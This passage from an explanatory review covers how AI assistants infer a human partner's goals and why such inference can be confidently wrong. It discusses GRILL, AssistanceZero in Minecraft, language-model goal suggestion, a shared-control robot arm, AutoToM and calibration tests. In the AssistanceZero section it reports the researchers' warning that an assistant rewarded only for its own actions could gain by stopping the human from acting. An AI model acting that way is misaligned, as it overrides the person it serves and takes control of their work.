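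GRILL earned more on average than three other learning methods, though on the corner tiles the difference was small when the agents shared at least one goal. When they shared no goals on those tiles, every method over-collaborated to some degree. The worst, a general-purpose learner with no model of its teammate, chose the correct tile less than 30% of the time.

In the foraging world, the three other methods made all three kinds of mistake. GRILL never pursued worthless goals, almost never over-collaborated, and chose worthwhile goals more than 90% of the time. That figure overstates how well it chose, because a small fruit that the agent can pick alone counts as worthwhile even when a better joint one is available. GRILL under-collaborated whenever there was some overlap, slightly more than the methods it beat. Its advantage seems to come mostly from not wasting effort.

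Taylor-Davies and colleagues then made the signal of the teammate's goals noisier in the foraging world to see when modelling the teammate is worthwhile. GRILL-M scored 5.5% higher than plain GRILL with the usual clear signal, 95.2% higher with the noisiest signal, and 142.6% higher with no signal. Part of that growth may come from plain GRILL's score shrinking as the signal fades, which makes any given gain larger in percentage terms. Still, it makes sense that modelling helps more when the goals are hidden, because the teammate's actions are then the only clue to them. Most ad hoc agents get no such signal, so the 142.6% figure is more relevant to them, although it comes from a single environment with one teammate and nothing hidden except that teammate's goals.

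## When the possible tasks cannot be listed

So far, somebody has always given the newcomer a list of possible tasks. That works for a kitchen with two dishes, but not for someone building a particular house or writing a particular report. Almost every method so far does some computation for each task on its list, and the list can grow much faster than the thing being built. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, note that nine to eleven lettered blocks can spell between 150 and 800 English words. A small building plot in the video game Minecraft allows more than 10^400 houses. A computer checking a billion houses every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^27 of them.

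The newcomer can get around this by predicting the goal in parts, so it never has to consider whole houses one by one. Alternatively, a language model can suggest a few plausible goals, which the newcomer then weighs in the usual way.

### One block at a time

AssistanceZero takes the first route. Laidlaw and colleagues tested it in a simplified Minecraft, on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid where each location holds one of ten block types, including air. Only the human knows what the finished house should look like. The team gains a point for each block the human or the assistant correctly places or removes, and loses a point for each mistake.

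A neural network takes in everything that has happened so far and gives, for each location, the probability of each block type in the finished house. That is only 11,000 probabilities. They are enough to work out the expected points from any single action, because the score adds up block by block. If the assistant gives probability p to oak at an empty location, placing oak there earns on average

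p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

So placing a block pays off immediately only if the assistant is more than 50% sure of it.

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard algorithm for learning by trial and error, and it learned to build almost nothing. Its early guesses were mostly wrong. Under this scoring, a block with a one in ten chance of being right loses 0.8 points on average, so the clearest lesson was to leave blocks alone. The assistant's reward also includes the human's points, which it can't control directly, and these make the effects of its own actions harder to detect.

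| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The human in these tests is a program that imitates people, and the assistant never saw the houses in training. The best PPO variant got credit only for its own actions, plus extra encouragement to place correct blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that giving the assistant credit only for its own actions could be dangerous, because it can gain by stopping the human from acting so that it can do the work itself.

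AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. Besides predicting the house, its network predicts the human's next action, suggests actions for the assistant and estimates how many points are still to come. A tree search uses these predictions to try out possible futures:

1. Pick an action for the assistant, favoring those that have done well in the search so far and those that the network recommends but the search has rarely tried.
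2. Draw the human's action at random from the network's predictions.
3. Work out what the world would look like next, and estimate the points by averaging over the predicted house.
4. Continue until the search reaches a situation it hasn't seen before. Add the network's estimate of the points still to come, and use the total to update the value of every action along the way.

After many repetitions, the assistant favors the actions that the search chose most often. The assistant predicts the house separately in each simulated situation, so the search, like Melo and Sardinha's planner, can account for how the human's next moves will reveal more about the goal.

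The search was necessary only for training. The trained assistant still built 27% of the house without it, because the network had learned to choose well by itself. Memory was more important, since the assistant's net contribution fell to about zero when Laidlaw and colleagues removed the network's memory of earlier steps.

Other systems that map past events directly to actions, without explicitly inferring what is hidden, have also struggled with new partners. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, trained sequence models on recorded games of Overcooked and tested them with unfamiliar partners. The models often did worse than random baselines and barely improved as they saw more of a partner. This is only indirect evidence about task inference, because the models had to infer the partner's policy, not the task.

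### Practising with the right kind of human

An assistant that practises with a simulated human learns to interpret that human's actions, even if real people act differently. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared eight simulated humans. Two learned to earn as many points as possible, and one of them, trained with PPO, approximates the noisily rational planner from goal recognition. Three imitated recordings of five people in 18 building sessions. The last three combined imitation with tree search to choose actions that were both humanlike and useful.

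The table shows the two point-maximizers and the best predictor from each of the other groups. The first column is the probability that each model typically gave to what a person did. It is converted from the paper's prediction error, assuming the error is measured with natural logarithms.

| Simulated human | Probability of person's real action | House built alone in 3 minutes | In 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
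| Maximizes points (PPO) | 0.0005% | 79% | 99% |
| Maximizes points (tree search) | 0.1% | 82% | 100% |
| Imitates people | 15% | 9% | 41% |
| Imitates people and plans | 14% | 26% | 75% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% |

There are just over 20,000 possible actions, so a model that guessed at random would give each a probability of about 0.005%. The PPO model did ten times worse than that. The pure imitation model predicted single actions best but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated over a long session. Adding planning reduced accuracy only slightly and brought the model close to human speed.

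Assistants trained with the two point-maximizers did worst when paired with the full range of simulated humans. An assistant trained with a perfectly efficient builder may read too much into an ordinary person's detours, as an observer does when it sets the rationality parameter too high. The assistants trained with the planning imitators seemed to do best. Laidlaw and colleagues chose one of these for their remaining tests. This assistant reduced its simulated partner's actions from 245 to 179 and built 26% of the house.

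They then tested it with 16 people. Each participant built the same house five times. They first built it alone for practice, then built it four more times in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an imitation-trained assistant and with an expert human. Participants rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

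The imitation-trained assistant was a weak baseline because it had only nine recorded sessions from which to learn how a human assistant behaves, although it had also trained on 10,000 simulated building sessions. The study is therefore stronger evidence that AssistanceZero helps real people than that imitation cannot help them.

Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. In one example, it built the walls too tall. The human broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then removed the others. A program that made a separate inference for each location would have learned only about the one block. AssistanceZero's network was trained on many houses, and had presumably learned that the walls of a house tend to be the same height.

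Predicting each part separately still loses some information. Suppose a wall will be either all oak or all brick, with equal probability. The network gives each material 50% at every location, just as it would if each block were chosen independently. The loss does no harm when the score counts correct blocks, and the first block the human places will probably reveal the material. It would matter more for a document, where a paragraph written for one version of the argument may be useless in another.

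### Suggesting a few goals and testing them

The second route needs something that can suggest goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues studied how people do this, using the word-building game from Ramírez and Geffner's tests but without giving participants a list of words. If a person stacks I on top of N and K, "pink" comes to mind. If the person then puts T on top of P, "pink" is still a natural way to complete the letters, but it no longer explains the actions, because covering P would be strange if P had to go on the stack next.

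Their program follows the same two steps. After each action, a simple model of English spelling suggests words that would complete the letters stacked so far. The program then gives each suggested goal g the weight

w(g) = P(g) × P(actions so far | g) ÷ Q(g)

P(g) is the prior and Q(g) is the probability of suggesting g. Dividing by Q(g) keeps a goal from seeming more likely just because it is suggested more often. If soup and curry are equally common but the program suggests soup six times as often, each suggestion of soup should count a sixth as much as each suggestion of curry. The program keeps a few goals, drawn at random according to their weights, and repeats the process after the next action. This is a particle filter, a standard way to approximate a large set of probabilities with a small, changing set of weighted guesses.

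Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the program's guesses with those of 100 people in 16 scenarios. On a scale from 0 to 1, the program's overlap with people's guesses was between 0.33 and 0.36, compared with 0.31 for a program that considered every possible word and 0.30 to 0.32 for suggestions alone. These differences are small, and the researchers had tuned the models to match people. Scenarios like "pink" are more convincing, because in them both the people and the full program were considerably more accurate than suggestions alone.

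The program behaved most like people when it kept only two guesses at a time. It also made some of the same mistakes. In one scenario, misleading early moves led both the program and people to favor "atom" and "custom", and both were slow to drop those guesses.

A language model can suggest possible tasks in a kitchen. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses one to generate the hypotheses for inverse planning, which researchers often have to define by hand. *MindZero* (2026) trains a model to suggest hypotheses that make the observed actions likely. Models that take images can infer a task from the results of a teammate's actions, like the newcomer who noticed the missing onions. In *Event-Driven Proactive Assistive Manipulation with Grounded Vision-Language Planning* (2026), a robot compares the workspace before and after a person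 moves something, infers what the person is trying to do and helps without being asked.

### Sharing control of a robot arm

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a particle filter for a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The robot has no list of possible goals in advance. It tries to work out what the person wants to do and gently moves the arm in the right direction.

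The program first describes the scene in words and gives a language model that description, along with the goals that the person has already completed or rejected. Many copies of the same request run in parallel, and each suggests one goal as an action and an object, such as "open oven". The program goes through the suggestions one by one and groups those that mean the same thing. It stops when its estimate of coverage, the chance that the next suggestion would be one it has already seen, reaches 95%:

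coverage = 1 − (goals suggested exactly once) ÷ (suggestions so far)

Suppose the first suggestion is to put away the mustard. Of the next 19, ten are to open the oven, six to pick up the sponge and three to pour coffee. Only the mustard has come up exactly once in 20 suggestions, so coverage is 95% and the program stops collecting suggestions. It drops the mustard and gives the other goals starting probabilities of 53%, 32% and 16%, in proportion to how often the model suggested them.

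The program then works out how the robot would move for each goal and compares that with the joystick. With θ for a goal,

P(joystick | θ) ∝ exp(β × (cos + 1))

Here cos is 1 if the two movements point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose the person pushes the joystick straight towards the sponge, while the oven is 60 degrees to one side and the coffee 120 degrees. With β at 1, the first update makes the sponge and the oven equally likely, at 47% each. After four updates in the same direction, the sponge's probability is 82%.

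The robot starts helping once a goal passes 80%. Even then, the person's input makes up 90% of the arm's movement and the robot's 10%, so the person can always overrule it. No goal can rise above 95%, so that a mistake can still be corrected. If the joystick points more than 90 degrees away from the planned movement for every goal, the robot stops helping, and the language model's next suggestions reflect this.

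If the robot doesn't know how to do something, it assumes a straight line towards the object and records the person's movements. The language model then uses the recording to write a program for next time.

Twelve people tried the system on a set of tabletop tasks. They also used the joystick without help and tried two other assistants, CASPER and SAPS. CASPER uses a language model to infer one goal and then takes over completely. SAPS doesn't infer anything, because the person tells it the goal out loud.

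For tasks where the assistants had relevant skills or training, the particle filter had a higher success rate and shorter completion times than either of the other assistants. It also identified the goal more accurately than CASPER, which participants said kept interrupting them with wrong guesses. Eleven of the twelve participants preferred the particle filter overall. People using the joystick alone succeeded about as often and finished about as quickly, but they spent more time steering than those using the particle filter.

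For unfamiliar tasks, the particle filter's success rate reached 100% on the third attempt, compared with about 67% for SAPS. This comparison is unfair because participants repeated those tasks only with the particle filter, which gave them practice they didn't get with SAPS.

The study also doesn't show how much the changing list of goals contributed. Unlike the particle filter, CASPER keeps only one guess and takes full control, and a wrong guess does much less damage when the robot supplies a tenth of the movement. A version that supplied the same small share of the movement but used a fixed list of goals would have helped to separate these effects.

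If the program follows the stopping rule literally, it can stop too early. If the first two suggestions are the same goal, no goal has come up exactly once, so estimated coverage is already 100%. The program would stop with that single goal and give it a probability near 1 before the person touched the joystick. With the proportions in the example, this would happen more than a third of the time. A minimum number of suggestions would prevent it, but Fu and colleagues don't mention one.

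### Who should weigh the evidence?

In the particle filter, the language model suggests goals and a simple formula weighs them. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) answers questions about what people want or believe. Its language model suggests a few hypotheses and also estimates how probable each observation or action would be under each one. The program then combines these estimates with Bayes' rule. If the answer is too uncertain, the program adds another hidden factor, such as what the person has seen, or includes earlier time steps.

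In one example, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses. A monkey then damages them without her noticing, and she starts making a bouquet. AutoToM has to infer whether she thinks the roses are fresh. Its first attempt leaves out her actions and gives each answer 50%. It then adds her actions and her goal, which are evidence that she thinks the roses are fresh, since someone who wants to make a beautiful bouquet probably wouldn't use roses she believed were damaged.

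With GPT-4o as its language model, AutoToM scored 81% across five sets of questions, compared with 63% for GPT-4o alone. Hand-designed versions scored 83%, so automating the design lowered the score only slightly. The later conference version of *AutoToM* (2025) also outperformed large reasoning models. But the florist question supplies both possible answers. Questions like this test whether a system can weigh hypotheses more than whether it can think of the right one.

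The newest direct test of language models as goal recognizers, by Gusmão and colleagues, also supplied the candidates. GPT-5.4 did best when it could see every action, but even then its accuracy depended heavily on the type of problem:

| Problem | Candidate goals | Actions seen | GPT-5.4 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus activities | 2 | 5 | 100% |
| Package deliveries | 7 | 22 | 96% |
| Stacking blocks | 20 | 15 | 77% |
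| Robots at a dock | 7 | 52 | 54% |

The delivery and dock problems had about the same number of candidates, but the dock plans were more than twice as long. The dock problems also involve many interdependent objects, so length may not be the only cause. The landmark method and the much slower GPT-OSS-20B each got 93% of the dock problems right. Some language models can evidently weigh a long series of actions, but others can't do so reliably, so there is still a case for letting the model suggest goals and using a separate calculation to weigh the actions.

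Language models also need categories they can interpret. In *RECOLLAB*, Wallace, Siddique and Cao (2025) asked a model to sort Overcooked partners into five types, using summaries of their behavior and descriptions of the types. The model was right 66%, 39% and 35% of the time in three kitchens, compared with 20% for random guessing. Adding similar examples from earlier games raised its accuracy to 92%, 77% and 96%. A model can use general knowledge to guess that someone holding a sponge may want to clean a plate, but that knowledge seems to help less with the habits of an artificial Overcooked partner.

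### Goals that nobody suggests

A coverage of 95% in the particle filter means that the language model has mostly stopped generating new goals, not that there is a 95% chance that the person's goal is on the list. If the model never generates a goal, querying it again won't show that the goal is missing. The program also discards any goal that was generated only once, so it tends to lose unusual goals even when the model does generate them.

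Some goals, such as arranging the mugs by size or keeping the table clear for a guest, don't fit the format because they aren't actions on a single object. The robot might still help with individual steps, but it couldn't represent the reason for them.

When the joystick points away from every goal on the list, Fu and colleagues' robot has an explicit sign that something is missing. On a crowded table, though, almost any movement is roughly towards something. A person reaching for the sponge to put it in the microwave looks just like one reaching for it to clean a plate. The robot can help with the reach in either case, but can detect the difference only afterwards.

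A program can also add a missing goal to its list later. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues included uncommon words such as "chump" because they expected both people and the program to miss them at first. Once more letters are in place, the program can suggest the word and check it against every action since the beginning. The robot arm's program, as Fu and colleagues describe it, initially weights new goals only by how often the language model suggested them. That makes sense when the person has finished one job and started another, but in the middle of a job it ignores the evidence from the person's earlier actions.

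AssistanceZero's network gives every block type some probability at every location, so no house is ruled out in advance. An unusual house should make the network uncertain, and if few blocks have a probability above 50%, the assistant will place few of them. But if the house looks ordinary at first, the network may assign high probability to the ordinary version and the assistant may build it. The first sign of the mistake will then be the human breaking the assistant's blocks.

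AutoToM looks for more evidence only when its answer is uncertain, so it can settle on a wrong answer when the true task is missing from its hypotheses. Suppose the cook is making curry, but the language model's list contains only soup and salad. If the cook's actions are very unlikely for soup and a hundred times less likely for salad, and the two started out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives soup a probability of about 99%, and AutoToM would accept that answer and stop looking for evidence.

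## Why the inference can be confident and wrong

A newcomer can become confident that the cook is making soup when the cook is making curry, because curry isn't on its list of possible tasks. It can be just as wrong when the true task is on the list, because it may misjudge the cook, count the same evidence several times, or misread the effects of its own help.

### The closest task on the list

Suppose a teammate turns left at 60% of junctions. One listed task predicts left turns 90% of the time and the other predicts them 20% of the time, so neither is right. A left turn multiplies the odds of the first task by 4.5, and a right turn multiplies the odds of the second by 8. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding, the average turn favors the first task by

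0.6 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.8) = 0.071

After 100 turns, 60 of them to the left, this adds up to 7.1, or odds of more than a thousand to one, so the newcomer is about 99.9% sure of a task that nobody has.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved the general result that, under certain conditions, belief ends up confined to a particular set of the listed options even if none of them is true. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended this to much richer models and showed that belief concentrates near the options with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence measures how much worse an option predicts, on average, than the truth. Here it is 0.31 for the first task and 0.38 for the second, and the difference is the 0.071 above.

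The closest task in this sense may not be the closest in percentage points. If the teammate turned left 57% of the time, that would be nearer to 90% than to 20%, but belief would still settle on the second task, because right turns are rare under the first task and so are strong evidence against it. The two tasks fit equally well when the teammate turns left about 58% of the time. A newcomer watching such a teammate would keep swinging between near-certainty in one task and near-certainty in the other. Berk also gave an example in which belief doesn't converge, though Berk's *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970) set out conditions under which it converges to certainty.

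Chance also affects which task the newcomer infers. A teammate who turns left 60% of the time has about a 62% chance of making at least 59 left turns in 100, which would leave the newcomer at least 97% sure of the first task. The chance of 57 or fewer is about 30%, and the newcomer would then be at least 97% sure of the second. Exactly 58 would leave the newcomer undecided. Two newcomers could watch the same teammate on different days, both become nearly certain, and disagree. After 1,000 turns, about one newcomer in ten would still favor the second task. With even longer observation, newcomers would come to agree on the first task, which is wrong.

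A coin toss would predict this teammate's actions better than either task does, so a newcomer would see a warning sign if it checked how well the task it considers most likely predicts them. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) uses a similar sign, that the person's actions look far from optimal under every listed objective. Ordinary updating does not use this sign. Bervoets, Faure and Renou, who work in Berk's framework, argue that a learner can sometimes do better with a rule other than Bayes' when the truth may be missing from its list of hypotheses.

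When language models list a person's possible goals, they often leave out the true goal or rank it low. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) simulated a robot that wasn't told which goals a person might have. A small language model used alone ranked the right goal first 56% of the time and in the top three 87% of the time. A larger model did worse, at 45% and 75%. The robot made 11 to 13 mistakes per interaction with either model.

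### Mistakes and missing abilities

A wrong teammate model can mislead the newcomer even when the true task is on its list. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a maze with three colored gems, some behind locked doors. Each key worked only once. In one scene, an agent wanted the red gem, which was behind two doors. It had picked up only one of the keys, used it on the first door and got stuck.

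People recognized that the agent wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened, even though they could see that it would never reach it. The noisily rational model instead gave the red gem a lower probability and the yellow gem a higher one, because the yellow gem was the only one the agent could still reach without a key. In that model, agents can take a wrong step but always plan the whole problem through, so an agent that wanted the red gem would be unlikely to have wasted the key. A model that allowed for short-sighted planning matched people's judgments about the red gem, and its correlation with their judgments across all 16 scenes was 0.87.

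Alanqary and colleagues' experiment shows that adding random noise to actions is a poor substitute for modeling a bad plan. It doesn't show how common such mistakes are, because the scenes were designed to contain them.

False beliefs have a similar effect. Suppose the salad bowls are in the left cupboard and the pots are in the right. A cook who knows this goes left 90% of the time for salad and 10% of the time for soup, so one trip to the left raises the newcomer's belief in salad from 50% to 90%. If there is a 30% chance that the cook has the cupboards mixed up, the newcomer's belief should rise only to 66%. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) handles such cases by inferring an agent's goal and its beliefs together. But the same actions can fit more than one combination of goal and beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how behavior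 only partly identifies an agent's world model, its picture of how things work.

A missing ability is harder to spot, because the cook may never do anything that looks like a mistake. In the earlier example, the cook could go to the onions or the lettuce. Now there is a third option, fetching a heavy pot, which is worth 8 if the task is soup and 1 if it is salad. The cook is making soup but can't lift the pot because of a bad shoulder, so they go to the onions instead.

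With β at 1, a newcomer who thinks the cook could have fetched the pot expects a cook making soup to choose the onions only 5% of the time, because the pot is much more valuable. It expects a cook making salad to choose them 27% of the time, so the trip to the onions looks like evidence for salad. If the newcomer knew about the shoulder, the same trip would raise its belief in soup to 77%.

The table shows what happens if the cook makes the same choice again. The second newcomer starts out believing there is a 10% chance that the cook can't lift the pot, whatever the dish.

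| Trips to the onions | Belief in salad, assuming the cook can lift the pot | Belief in salad, allowing a 10% chance that the cook can't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 67% |
| 2 | 97% | 47% |
| 3 | 99% | 22% |

Both newcomers favor the wrong dish at first. With more evidence, the first becomes more certain of it, while the second corrects its mistake. These results are calculated from the softmax formula and assume that each option keeps the same value on every trip. They also show that a little doubt at the start is enough for the newcomer to correct itself, provided it treats the bad shoulder as a lasting condition that can explain all the trips.

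*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies the general problem of an observer who is wrong about what someone could have chosen. In its example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, one of which costs more, holds fewer peanuts and has flashy packaging. A shopper notices only that pack and buys it. A robot that thinks the shopper compared both packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

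In one study, simulated people demonstrated routes across grids that contained lava, and the robot was given a wrong list of the routes each person could have chosen. The robot tended to be overconfident when its list left out some of the person's real options, and underconfident when the list included all of them plus extra ones. The median loss in route quality was zero for every type of error, so the robot usually planned an equally good route anyway.

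But some cases were much worse than the average. In the worst type, the robot wrongly believed that the best route was open, and the person had options that the robot didn't know about. The loss in reward averaged 2.1 and reached 24.7, while the largest losses for the two most similar types were 1.2 and 1.6. In one example, the person could choose only between bad routes and took the less bad one. That route was the longest on the robot's list and had the most lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted a long route with lava.

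Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming that a person has too many options rather than too few. This seems reasonable if the person could have chosen the best option. In the kitchen, though, the pot is the best option and the one the cook lacks, so adding it to the cook's assumed options causes the error.

An agent could first estimate its teammate's abilities. Tisnikar and colleagues tested this with the goal already known. They recorded 225 games of Overcooked in which 15 people played with some of ten abilities switched off, such as handling plates or delivering dishes. Their basic method simulates one plan for each combination of abilities and keeps those whose plans resemble what the person did. It often kept very few, because people didn't follow the predicted plan even when the simulated abilities matched their own. Its error was between 0.46 and 0.75, depending on which abilities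 were missing. An improved method, which compares each person with up to 50 different plans, reduced the error to between 0.27 and 0.39.

That is a large improvement on a weak starting point. The errors appear to be the share of the ten abilities that the method got wrong. If so, assuming that everyone could do everything would have been nearly as good in two of the three conditions. Three abilities were missing in each of those, so that assumption would have had an error of 0.30, compared with 0.29 and 0.27 for the improved method. An agent that must also infer the goal has a harder problem, because either a different goal or a missing ability could explain why a teammate avoids the plates.

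### How small an error can matter

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that some tiny errors in a teammate model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies the same way. If the observer is even slightly wrong about how much the teammate discounts future rewards, or about the effects of actions, the distance between the inferred and true rewards cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5. They describe rewards that far apart as nearly unrelated.

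The proofs rely on unusual reward functions that add reward when an agent makes progress and subtract it later. At one discount rate, the added and subtracted amounts cancel exactly and do not affect behavior. At any other rate, a little is left over, and if the amounts are large enough, this remainder outweighs the reward for the real task.

This is a worst case. A list containing only soup and salad has no such rewards, and Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may avoid the problem, but they note that the true reward must then be among those that remain. A designer who shortens the list to exclude strange explanations is also more likely to exclude the right one.

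More reassuringly, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the error stays limited if some reward close to the true one explains the behavior. A wrong rationality parameter is especially harmless because it only changes the scale of the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate reach the same conclusion about this parameter.

However, a wrong β can do real harm when the list of tasks is short. Suppose a cook making soup faces the original choice between onions and lettuce, but is so distracted that β is really 0.1. This cook goes to the onions only 55% of the time. A newcomer who sets β to 1 expects a cook to choose onions 88% of the time when making soup and 27% when making salad, so 55% is closer to salad. After 30 choices in these proportions, the newcomer is about 99% sure of the wrong dish. If the list also contained soup with all its values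 divided by ten, the newcomer would come to favor that version instead and would still heat the stock. The theoretical results allow rewards to be scaled this way, but a list containing only "soup" and "salad" does not.

### One decision counted many times

The newcomer can also go wrong by treating actions from the same decision as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose the cook decides once to go to the onions, then takes five steps to reach them. A newcomer who treats every step as a new decision, with likelihoods of 88% for soup and 27% for salad, multiplies the odds of soup by 3.3 five times. It ends up 99.7% sure of soup, when one decision justifies only 77%.

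*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by having the observer infer the agent's plan as well as its goal. In the paper's model, an agent plans ahead for a limited time, carries out the resulting partial plan, and plans again only when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. Once the observer knows the plan, further steps along it provide no new evidence about the goal.

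Counting every decision five times makes the newcomer overconfident, but it doesn't change which dish the evidence favors in the long run, so later decisions can correct an early mistake. Ignoring a lasting habit can be worse. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) gives each goal several possible policies and, at every step, averages an action's probability over all of them with equal weights. Equal weights make sense for the first step, but after that, someone who keeps to one policy has usually given some evidence of which one it is.

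For example, suppose people making soup circle the counter counterclockwise, turning left 90% of the time, or clockwise, turning left 10% of the time. People making salad turn left 60% of the time. Someone making soup goes counterclockwise and turns left on nine of ten turns. A newcomer who averages the two soup policies at each step expects soup makers to turn left only 50% of the time, so its belief in salad rises to 80%. A newcomer who calculates the probability of all ten turns under each policy before averaging is 83% sure of soup. If the pattern continues, the first newcomer becomes almost certain of salad, even though it had considered both the true goal and the true policy. This example is a calculation from the formula, not one of the paper's experiments.

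### Help that creates its own evidence

So far, the cook's behavior has not depended on what the newcomer believed. But if the cook adapts to the newcomer's help, the cook's behavior can make a wrong belief look right.

Suppose the guests have ordered salad, but the newcomer guesses soup and heats the stock. The cook doesn't want to waste the stock, so it goes to the onions 88% of the time, just as it would if the guests had ordered soup. The newcomer expects a cook making salad to go to the onions only 27% of the time, because that is what the cook would do alone. After five choices at the cook's actual rate, the newcomer is 98% sure of soup. If the newcomer had guessed salad and washed the lettuce first, the cook would have carried on with the salad, and the newcomer would have become confident in the right dish.

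A newcomer who understood how the cook adapts would stay at 50%, since the cook now does the same thing for either dish. That is an improvement, but the newcomer still wouldn't know the order. Melo and Sardinha's computer buyers can similarly get stuck in the wrong jobs, because both jobs give the teammate the same best responses.

The newcomer's situation resembles a self-confirming equilibrium, which Fudenberg and Levine defined in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993). In such an equilibrium, each player does what is best given their beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs, but they can still be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently. The newcomer correctly predicts that the cook will go to the onions after the newcomer heats the stock. It is wrong about what the cook would do if the newcomer washed the lettuce, and it never finds out because it never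 washes any. The match is not exact, since the newcomer is also wrong about the reward.

Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study the closest general problem, in which an agent with a possibly wrong model repeatedly acts, sees the result and updates its belief. They note that much earlier work assumed the agent's action would eventually settle, but sometimes it doesn't. In the kitchen, the newcomer's actions can affect which wrong model predicts best, so the newcomer could in principle keep switching between dishes too.

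The kitchen example is derived from these ideas. No experiment described so far isolates this effect in ad hoc agents, so it is unclear how often it happens in practice.

### Two newcomers and no informed teammate

Suppose two newcomers join a kitchen that makes two dishes, equally often, while the cook is out of the room. Each assumes that the other knows which dish to make. One starts with the onions. The other sees this, becomes 77% sure of soup and goes to the onions too, which the first takes as evidence of soup. If they continue, each is 99% sure of soup after watching the other make four trips. But the first trip was random, so they have an even chance of being wrong.

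Their agreement also makes the error harder to notice, because a third newcomer would see two teammates who both appear to know what they are doing.

Newcomers are less overconfident when they allow for a partner who doesn't know the dish. Suppose each newcomer gives a 50% chance that the other is also new, and assumes that a new partner either starts at random or copies what it sees 88% of the time. If both keep going to the onions, the newcomer who moved second never becomes more than about 73% sure of soup. The one who moved first stops at about 67%, because its partner could have been copying from the beginning. These figures are derived, like the rest of this example, and depend on each newcomer recognizing that its own actions may have influenced the other.

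### What watching longer can fix

More observation helps when the newcomer's model includes the true explanation and the teammate's behavior differs from what the wrong explanation predicts. It can then correct an unlucky start or a bad prior, as long as that prior gave the true explanation some probability. It can also correct a false belief about the cupboards, since a cook who finds bowls instead of pots will usually go to the other cupboard.

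| Source of the error | Effect of watching longer |
|---|---|
| Occasional slips that the model allows for | Corrects it |
| True task missing from the list | Usually settles on the closest wrong task |
| Lasting inability or bad planning missing from the model | Can deepen it |
| Inability included as a possibility | Corrects it if the actions differ enough |
| Every decision counted several times | Eventually corrects it, after too much early confidence |
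| Lasting habit averaged away at each step | Can deepen it |
| Teammate adapting to the wrong help | Deepens it, or has no effect if the model includes the adaptation |
| Newcomers who each assume the other is informed | Deepens it |

A teammate's skill may change as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on inferring rewards from imperfect people assumed that their policies stayed the same over time. If a teammate is still learning to cook, their later actions may be much better evidence than their first few, but a newcomer that treats their skill as fixed will give the early mistakes too much weight.

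### How overconfident are current systems?

A well-calibrated system is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. Calibration error is the average gap between a system's confidence and its accuracy. In *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation*, Du, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the calibration of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that can interpret images, by having it predict the next action of a person wearing a camera in a kitchen. They compared using a single answer with several ways of combining five answers.

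| Method | First guess correct | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 16% | 0.24 |
| Agreement among five answers | 16% | 0.60 |
| Combined ranking of five answers | 15% | 0.70 |

A system that is right only 16% of the time can't be underconfident by much, so most of the larger calibration errors must be overconfidence. Combining answers made the overconfidence worse and left accuracy about the same. This resembles counting one decision several times, because five answers from the same model are likely to repeat the same mistake. On a second, harder set of videos, accuracy was 3%, and calibration errors were between 0.25 and 0.64.

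These figures cover one small model and its predictions of the next action, not the goal. Gusmão and colleagues tested goal inference directly. In their robot dock problems, with half the actions visible, GPT-5.4 named an average of 1.1 goals out of about seven but included the right one only 26% of the time. The landmark method also named an average of 1.1 but included the right one 73% of the time. In a block-stacking problem, GPT-5.4 correctly narrowed the candidates to four, including the true goal, but then chose a wrong one. A model that names a single goal isn't necessarily certain of it, since that goal may have scored only slightly higher than the next. Still, a robot that acted on GPT-5.4's top answer in the dock problems would usually have helped with the wrong goal.

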